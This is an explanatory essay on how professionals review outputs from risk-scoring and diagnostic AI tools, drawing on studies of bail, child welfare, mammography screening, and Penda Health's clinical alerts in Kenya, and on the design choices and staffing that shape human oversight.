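State law ruled out letting the tool decide alone, so the researchers modelled what would have happened if it had. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that children whom the tool skipped would be no worse off. The second assumption favours the tool. Teams with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's claim that the combination would outperform automation is therefore stronger than its evidence on harm, although matching the tool under an assumption that favours it is a respectable result for the social workers. The evidence on who gets investigated is firmer. Using the tool alone would have led to investigations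 of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the social workers investigated without it.

Allegheny County partly automates the decision by making an investigation the default for the highest scores. In Colorado, such a rule might have helped before teams had the tool. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above when they could. Teams with the score were therefore already finding most of the children that a compulsory rule would have caught.

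### The case for letting the tool decide

The largest gap between a tool and professionals comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as they question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In the simulated cases, it started with only the patient's initial complaint and had to ask for everything else.

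Microsoft's diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, the system was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. The system's tests would also have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests.

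With a gap that wide, letting a doctor overrule the tool can easily do more harm than good. Suppose the doctor would have been right in 10 of the 17 hard cases in every 100 that the tool gets wrong. The figure of 10 is invented, but the totals match the study.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 26 | 57 | 83 |
| Tool wrong | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

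A doctor who overrode the tool in only those 10 cases would raise accuracy to 93%. But in another 57 cases, the doctor disagrees with the tool and is wrong, so overriding it would give the patient the wrong diagnosis. If the doctor overrides the tool in more than 10 of those 57, patients would be better off with the tool alone, even if the doctor also corrects it in the first 10. A doctor who corrects only five of the tool's errors has to make fewer than five wrong overrides to improve on it. Most of the bail judges did not choose their overrides nearly that well.

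The tool's advantage over physicians should also grow as language models improve, even if no one builds a new medical product. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) reports that most of the improvement came from the underlying language models. GPT-5 alone was right in 78.9% of the hard cases, and Microsoft's system added only about four points. There is also evidence from outside Microsoft's simulation. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency department cases.

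This argument has gaps. Specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases as hard as those in the *New England Journal*, and the study included neither, as Qubit notes. The physicians also worked without the system, so the figures don't measure how well a doctor would do with it. Still, a hospital would need a good reason to assume that its doctors would override the system in the right cases.

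### Replies

One good reason might be that the doctor has information that the tool lacks. A simulated case file contains everything needed for the diagnosis, but a real one doesn't always. The Colorado tool used the family's history but not the report that had just come in. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation.

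In the bail study, all 62 judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but for most of them it made their decisions worse. An organisation could test whether extra information helps its own staff by having reviewers record, at the time of each override, what they knew that the tool did not, and later checking how those cases turned out. If overrides based on, say, a phone call with the family usually prove right and those based on general impressions do not, it can continue to allow the first kind and stop the second. It might also find that the useful facts can be added to the tool, which could remove the reviewer's advantage.

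Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun testing MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, with real patients, according to Qubit. Patients receive their usual care, and those who consent also interact with the system. Researchers then compare its advice with the doctors' decisions. This will show how often the system and the doctors disagree about patients rather than case files. To learn which was right, the researchers will also have to follow the patients long enough to establish what was wrong with them.

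A tool that beats the staff in one place may do worse than them in another, because the cases, the records and the staff all differ. The two bail studies illustrate the risk of applying one court's result to another. An organisation therefore needs to compare the error rates of the tool and of its staff on the same recent local cases, and to repeat the comparison whenever the software or the mix of cases changes. Where decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, as with bail, the organisation also needs some random variation in who decides or in who sees the score, because otherwise it can't learn what would have happened in the cases it turned away.

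But a drop in the tool's performance is a reason to keep a reviewer only if the reviewer would notice it. Several of the European recruiters and bankers complained that they never got feedback on whether their own decisions or the tool's had been right, and people without that feedback could go on approving a failing tool for a long time.

Other objections would stand even if the tool were better everywhere. A person who may go to jail, or lose a child, can reasonably want to explain themselves to someone who is able to change the outcome, however accurate the tool is. Surveys could establish how much people value a human decision, and the bail study gives a rough estimate of the extra misconduct that comes with one (2.4 percentage points). Whether human decisions are worth that extra misconduct is a moral and political question.

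A defendant can get a human decision with hardly a chance to be heard. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. If being heard is what matters, that is a stronger reason for longer hearings than for letting judges overrule the score.

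Someone must be accountable for decisions made with a tool, but that does not mean a person must decide each case. A hospital can take responsibility for choosing the tool, setting its threshold and checking its results, much as it does for its laboratory equipment. Putting a doctor's name on an output that the doctor had no time to check gives the patient someone to blame but does not improve the diagnosis.

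A better version of this argument is that people look harder for mistakes when they will have to answer for a decision. An organisation could test this by requiring a random half of its reviewers to defend their decisions to a colleague, then checking whether they catch more of the tool's errors than the other half without rejecting more of its correct answers. The test would not settle who should bear responsibility, which is a question for law and ethics.

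## Why do professionals follow wrong outputs and dismiss right ones?

The same professionals can rely on a tool too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they took the model's advice only 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted its advice only 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Telling these physicians to trust the model more would probably have led them to accept more of its wrong advice as well as more of its correct advice.

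### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. It is hard to measure because a tool's number is also evidence, so a sensible person should give it some weight.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared how people reacted to estimates from a statistical model and from another person. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, used nine facts about each of a set of American pupils to predict how the pupil had ranked in a national maths test. They received an estimate from either the model or the person, and the two never differed by more than two percentiles. Some participants could change the estimate, which was already filled in. They changed 63% of the estimates, about equally often for both sources, by an average of 6.7 percentiles for the model and 7.1 for the person. Special respect for machines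 therefore explains little of why participants stayed close to the estimates.

Participants' changes made the predictions slightly worse. The predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in a group that had to submit the estimates unchanged. Participants changed 60% of the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the others. They also made smaller changes to the worst estimates.

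Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but their participants had only the nine facts that the model used. A very large error usually meant that a pupil had done surprisingly well or badly given those facts, and participants had no way to see this from the screen. The result therefore applies best to reviewers who have no information beyond what the model uses.

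College admissions officers have much more information to work with. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant's likelihood of admission from 1 to 10, and showed officers one of the two scores at random. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. If officers anchored on the score, they should have been more likely to admit these applicants when shown the higher one. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

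The experiment shows that officers did not follow the score mechanically, but it may still have influenced them modestly. Officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score. The data cannot rule out that seeing the higher score raised this rate by about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions. In 45% of the disagreements, the scores also differed by just one point.

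### Automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
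|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*. They were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

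The drop may not be the same size in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the system. The figures also compare how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

*Automation bias in action*, a smaller study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compares how ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme performed with and without a commercial tool. The study tracked the eyes of the readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They worked unaided first and used the tool six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. When the tool marked something harmless, however,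 readers correctly cleared more of the women than they had unaided (39% against 21%).

These readers could dismiss a false alarm, but they seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. They also looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). Such a small change probably can't explain so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

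Advice from a language model can mislead doctors even when they have learned about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they chose. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

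The physicians with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. Half of the recommendations in the altered set were also sound. These averages therefore probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the altered advice was worse than none.

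People also defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A citation gives the reader something to check, but in the study of 46 physicians, they accepted advice more readily when it had one, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians who had initially been wrong took correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. Those who had initially been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it did not. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that many physicians treated a citation as evidence that someone had already checked the answer.

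### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in experiments that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Sele and Chugunova note that people in those experiments who had not seen the algorithm perform either had no preference or preferred it. In Sele and Chugunova's own study, participants knew that the model was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but they never saw it get a particular pupil wrong. Given a choice between the model and an equally accurate person, they chose the model 66% of the time even when they could not change its estimate. Seeing a specific mistake may put people off more than knowing the average error.

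A tool's mistakes can be memorable. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three tools. One practitioner visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. She had complained repeatedly about out-of-date records, saw no improvement and ignored the tool. Another practitioner knew about the same problem but kept using the same tool. She had been invited to join a pilot to make the data more current.

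Ignoring a tool with old data may be sensible, but it is a mistake if the tool would still improve the decision despite its faults. Some of the practitioners who avoided their tool never considered whether it would. One objected that it might not be "100% accurate every time", but no social worker could meet that standard either.

### Agreement with one's own views

Some practitioners trusted the tool because its scores matched their own judgment. One told Snow that she could usually predict a family's score from its history, while another had doubts because some scores "just really didn't make sense". Snow also described an imaginary child whom the tool rated as low risk, but who had poor school attendance. Several practitioners would still have treated the case as high risk because they already believed poor attendance was a sign of harm at home.

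Doubting a surprising output can be reasonable. A doctor with strong evidence against a diagnosis should question a tool that suggests it. But people who check only the outputs they disagree with will miss the tool's errors that match what they already think.

Professionals' prejudices about race or nationality may persist when they use a tool. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Albright (2019) of a bail reform in Kentucky, which set a default recommendation based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override it in favour of harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers still showed a preference based on nationality when they used a tool that ignored it. Neither result shows what the decision makers were thinking, but both are consistent with people accepting a tool's advice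 more readily when it suits their prejudices.

### Heavy caseloads and false alarms

When most flags are false alarms, a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread will usually be right. The reviewer may never hear about the serious cases they dismissed, or may hear only months later. People therefore learn from daily experience to ignore the tool.

Flags also take time to check. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. The heavily marked images may have been harder to read, but if a department adds the tool without changing its targets, readers still have to make up the extra nine seconds on other work.

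Lack of time can also make people follow a tool more closely. Lee and colleagues refer to laboratory work in which people under time pressure anchored strongly on the score they were shown. A heavy caseload probably pushes staff toward whichever response is quicker. If one click closes an alert, busy staff will dismiss it. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written explanation, as with the Home Office's immigration tool, they have a reason to accept it. None of the studies described here varied caseloads at random, so they can't show how large either effect is.

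### Defensive choice

A professional may agree with a tool because agreement is easier to justify later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that staff may hesitate to override an output because they fear the consequences if the output turns out to have been right, but it does not measure how often this happens.

Social workers in child protection have an incentive to act on high scores. If a social worker dismisses a high score and the child is later injured, any inquiry will find the score in the file. A needless investigation can be very hard on a family, but it rarely leads to an inquiry.

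Professionals who simply trust the tool (automation bias) can be expected to follow low scores as well as high ones, while those who fear blame (defensive choice) can be expected to follow it mainly when it recommends caution. The one practitioner whom Snow classed as deferring to the tool said she would investigate a child with five warning flags even if her own contact with the child had given no cause for concern. Snow suspected that she was acting from fear of risk rather than trust in the tool, and found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement because of a low score.

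Fear of blame doesn't always determine what professionals decide. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, even though releasing someone who then commits a crime is the mistake more likely to make the news.

### Why interviews and experiments can disagree

Nine of Snow's 13 practitioners combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with some falling into more than one group. In the experiments, by contrast, radiologists and physicians often followed wrong advice.

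Part of the difference is that people in interviews can report only what they notice about themselves. The practitioner who would have acted on five flags had said earlier in the same interview that flags would not guide her decision, and she contradicted herself only when given an imaginary case. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the tool did not mark it would have even less to report, since the experience feels like reading a normal mammogram. Staff at two of Snow's four sites were also not yet using their tool in everyday work, so they could only predict how they would behave.

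Researchers plant many errors in experiments so that they have enough to count. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, as were half of the altered set in the Pakistani trial. A tool in daily use may be wrong much less often. This would give professionals fewer chances to be misled but may also make them less watchful, so it's unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate how often professionals are misled in practice.

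Professionals at work can often find information that the tool doesn't have. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study of a child welfare hotline by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in which staff were less likely to follow a score when it estimated the risk incorrectly, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Sele and Chugunova found the reverse among students who had only the model's inputs.

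Field studies may also measure something other than accuracy. The admissions experiment tested whether the score changed officers' decisions, not whether the decisions were right, because there is no agreed list of applicants who deserved a place. The result could have been the same whether officers ignored a useful score or weighed it wisely.

### What lies in the person and what the organisation controls

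Anchoring and the preference for agreeable evidence are ordinary human tendencies, so an organisation can't recruit people who lack them. Inexperience is also personal, but the organisation decides whether someone with five months' practice reads alone. Aversion is partly personal, since some people forgive a tool's mistakes more easily than others do. But in Snow's example, the organisation controlled whether the records were current and whether anyone acted on complaints about them.

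The organisation has more control over the remaining causes. It sets caseloads, often chooses the threshold that determines how many false alarms staff see, and decides what information they have besides the output. It also decides how to treat someone whose reasonable override turns out badly, which largely determines whether it is safer for staff to agree with the tool.

An organization can get some idea of where a problem lies by comparing reviewers on the same cases. If one person in ten misses what the tool missed, that person may need help. In the eye-tracking study, the median reader's detection rate fell by 32 percentage points, so the problem went well beyond one careless reader. A hospital with similar results would gain little from retraining only the worst performer.

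## How should the steps of a decision be arranged around a tool?

A tool's output can change a decision only if it arrives before someone has acted. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya where a language model checks clinicians' notes, first ran the check when the clinician sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check earlier, to when the clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and goes on to the next.

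Running checks earlier also caused problems. In testing, closing one alert set off a check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which led to a series of irrelevant pop-ups until engineers changed the trigger. Some clinicians who were used to writing up visits afterwards had to start doing it while the patient was still there.

A tool can help decide how much attention a case gets, such as whether one person or two should review it, without informing the final decision. If the tool is wrong, the case may not get a second review, but someone still examines it.

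### The tool's role

Researchers have tried tools in several roles in breast screening, which allows the roles to be compared on the same task. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The ScreenTrustCAD trial tested a tool as a replacement for one of them. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist plus the tool found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the tool alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

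The same trial also tested the tool as a third reader. The radiologists did not see its results, but any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that this did better than conventional reading. Unlike replacing a reader, however, it adds work. In a simulation with British mammograms, replacing the second reader with Google's tool cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. When the researchers ran the tool at 12 working sites, they had to reset the threshold because the cases differed too much from the earlier ones.

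A tool that recommends an answer on every case has the most influence on staff, for better or worse. A safety net interrupts only when it finds a problem, so it takes less of their time, but staff may assume that no alert means no problem, as the readers in the eye-tracking study of NHS screening seem to have done. Physicians who later rated the notes still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick for the diagnosis from Penda's tool. The equivalent figure for treatment was 33.6%.

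### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The best-tested way of sorting a queue comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard screening by two radiologists. For the others, a commercial tool called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

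For scores of 8 and above, the tool also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) that these marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on after reading the image themselves. They could see the overall score from the start, so their first reading was not fully independent. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

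| | With the tool | Two readers, no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

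With the tool, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Finding more is not always a benefit, since some cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer interval cancers with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that screening with the tool was no more than 20% worse, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by presenting the 12% as an established reduction.

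The trial tested the whole process at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting, the marks or the instruction to call back the highest scores. The radiologists were also experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Denmark's national programme had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with a tool, while the reading workload fell by a third. But there was no random assignment, so other changes in the programme may explain part of these results.

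### A safety net in Kenya

Penda's tool, AI Consult, needed a lot of work before clinicians acted on it. The first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks every visit in the background.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. For the rest, the software ran without showing its output. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

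| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases where an alert had helped, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20%, while in the other group it stayed at about 40%. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts by then, so the campaign probably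 doesn't explain the whole drop.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Penda has about 1,000 visits a day, so an extra 3.4 minutes on each would take 57 hours of clinicians' time daily.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze the results and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several of its staff are co-authors. The physicians weren't told which group each visit came from, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have biased their ratings. A bigger worry is that the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could have raised the ratings even if care was no better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

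A later randomised trial in the same network was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Agweyu and colleagues followed 9,691 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are also consistent with no benefit (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The median consultation was equally long in both groups, so the extra time in the first study may not last.

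Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Some patients clearly benefited. Njeri, a clinician quoted by Michigan Public (2026), credits the tool with catching a child's illness that a specialist later confirmed. But better notes do not always mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics who revised their plans after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

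### Judging before seeing the output

An obvious defence against anchoring is to have staff record their own view before they see the tool's output. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw a number before the background information they needed for an estimate, and others saw it afterwards. Those who saw the number first gave estimates closer to it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the tool's output with the image. Others had to record their findings before seeing the output and could then change them. Those who judged first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their findings. They took no longer, but found the tool less useful.

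The tool in that study was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its output immediately did slightly better than those who made their own judgment first. Judging first kept radiologists from adopting some of the tool's errors, but also some of its correct answers. The study had only 19 participants, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested a broader set of cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept an answer. These steps can include asking for a decision before showing the tool's advice, showing advice only on request, or making people wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these steps than when the tool simply explained its answer, but they liked the designs less. The steps mostly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, so a manager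 should not expect them to help every reviewer equally. Forcing people to reflect can also take more time, as Fogliato and colleagues point out.

Later studies have found mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate first and still gave the tool's advice almost as much weight as their own view. Time pressure increased the advice's influence.

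The Nigerian study is the most sobering because the health workers did much of what a careful designer would ask. They wrote a full plan before seeing any feedback and had been trained to adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed about a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Writing the plan first did not give them the knowledge to judge the advice.

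Judging first can also be a problem when the first judgement is badly wrong. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they initially disagreed with it strongly. Judging first therefore makes most sense when staff have useful information that the tool lacks. If they have only the tool's inputs and are less accurate than it is, asking for their view first may only make them harder to correct.

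### What the screen shows

Penda's first design showed only red alerts. Clinicians who saw nothing sometimes waited in case an alert was still on its way, so Penda added the green tick. It also had to let clinicians leave out more of a patient's history before a red alert appeared. The details were reasonable to ask for, but asking for all of them produced so many alerts that clinicians might have begun to ignore every alert.

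The screen can also show how uncertain an output is. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which seeing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust its house price estimates. But showing confidence made no significant difference to performance across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A confidence figure can help only if it is accurate and staff know what to do when it is low.

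*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a range rather than a single number. Suppose a tool flags cases that score 15 or higher, and the screen shows a score of 16 with a likely range of 12 to 19. The reviewer can see that the flag was a close call and that the file needs careful review. However, many ranges will cross the threshold, and if nearly all of them do, the range no longer helps a reviewer decide where to spend time.

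### Accepting and overriding

Under a rule like the Home Office's, officials must explain only rejections. The simplest remedy is to ask for a reason either way, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. If each reason takes a minute to write, 300 cases will add five hours of staff time, and some reviewers will paste the same sentence into every file. A form could instead ask which fact in the file mattered most, which is harder to answer without opening the file, though a reviewer could still guess.

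Equal effort is a sensible default, but there are sometimes good reasons to depart from it. The Swedish radiologists had to call back the women with the highest scores unless the score was an obvious false alarm, because an unnecessary test usually does less harm than a missed cancer. An organisation that makes a process favour the tool's output should do so deliberately, and only for outputs it knows are usually right.

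Clinicians at Penda could leave a red alert unresolved with at most one click, but being compared with colleagues put social pressure on them to resolve it. In the later trial, experts judged 918 of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. These results are a strong reason to encourage clinicians to take the alerts seriously. But experts also judged 42 of the alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician who wants a good ranking has a reason to follow those too.

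### Escalation and second opinions

Reviewers who disagree with a tool may most need a colleague's view but be the least likely to ask for it. In the study of veterinary radiologists, those who judged the case before seeing the tool's answer were less likely to want a second opinion when they and the tool disagreed. An organisation can instead send serious disagreements to a colleague automatically, as the third-reader design did. Ideally, the colleague should look at the case before seeing either answer, since otherwise the second opinion is open to the same anchoring as the first.

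Referrals take up other people's time, and the Swedish trial limited them by letting the radiologist decide whether to refer a case. An automatic rule needs a limit too, such as referring only disagreements where a mistake would be serious. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which models review queues mathematically, points out that a special route for exceptions has limited capacity of its own, so a second queue forms if too many cases use it.

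Some problems show up only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a radiologist can override a single output and report the pattern behind it. A clinical safety officer then looks for the same fault elsewhere, a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The scheme has no trial results, but it would address the problem at Britain's border, where staff sent corrections to a team that could not make them.

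### When the tool is down

In the Swedish trial, a software failure left 342 mammograms without a score, and two radiologists read them in the standard way. This was easy because half the women in the trial were having standard screening anyway. A clinic that had fully switched to the tool would find it harder. The trial's radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman with the tool and 2.07 without it, so a day's mammograms would take 80% more readings during an outage. Screening results can usually wait a few days, but a call about a child in danger can't, so a hotline needs enough trained staff on duty to work without the score.

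A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one, because staff may not notice it. Early in Penda's rollout, red alerts did not always appear. In that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The system also slowed down when more clinicians used it at once, which Penda discovered only by watching them work. Engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time under three seconds.

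The green tick helps because it confirms that the check has run. Staff also need to know what to do if no signal appears, and managers need a count of cases that went through unchecked so that someone can go back and check them.

### Fitting the flags to the time available

Ten reviewers who each have six hours a day for reviews have 3,600 minutes in total. If the tool flags 1,200 cases a day, they have three minutes for each. If a proper review takes twelve minutes, they can review only 300 cases a day.

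The organisation then has three honest choices. It can raise the threshold until the tool flags about 300 cases, and accept that it will miss more of the serious ones. It can add 30 reviewers to its current ten, because 1,200 proper reviews would need 40. Or it can keep the threshold and the staff, and acknowledge that the 900 cases they cannot properly review are automated decisions.

Looking briefly at every case doesn't solve the problem. Spending one minute on each of the 1,200 cases would take 1,200 minutes and leave enough time for 200 proper reviews. The other 1,000 people would have a reviewer's name on their file, but the reviewer would have had little chance of noticing a mistake.

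*Flow-by-Flow* suggests capping the total time that reviewers spend and letting the remaining cases wait. This protects the quality of each review but can leave people waiting a long time. If 1,200 cases arrive each day and reviewers finish 300, the backlog after five days is 4,500 cases, or 15 days' work. A cap therefore works only if reviewers can keep up with the average number of flagged cases, so that the queue grows only during peaks.

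Those peaks can be large. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated the review of suspicious transactions. In one dataset, 46% of transactions needed review on average, but a staff able to review 50% would have had too many to review in 40.8% of the simulated periods.

Small changes to the software can also change the amount of review work. In Yorke (2026), *Beyond accuracy*, a language model sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but when Yorke applied the same confidence threshold to each set-up, the share of answers flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. At twelve minutes a review, checking the flagged answers would take about two hours under the set-up with the fewest flags and 98 hours under the one with the most.

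The Swedish programme largely avoided this problem by calibrating the tool so that about a tenth of mammograms would get the top score, whatever the underlying numbers were. Flagging a fixed share of cases keeps the workload steady. But when serious cases become more common, more of them will fall below the line, so someone still has to check what the tool is leaving out.

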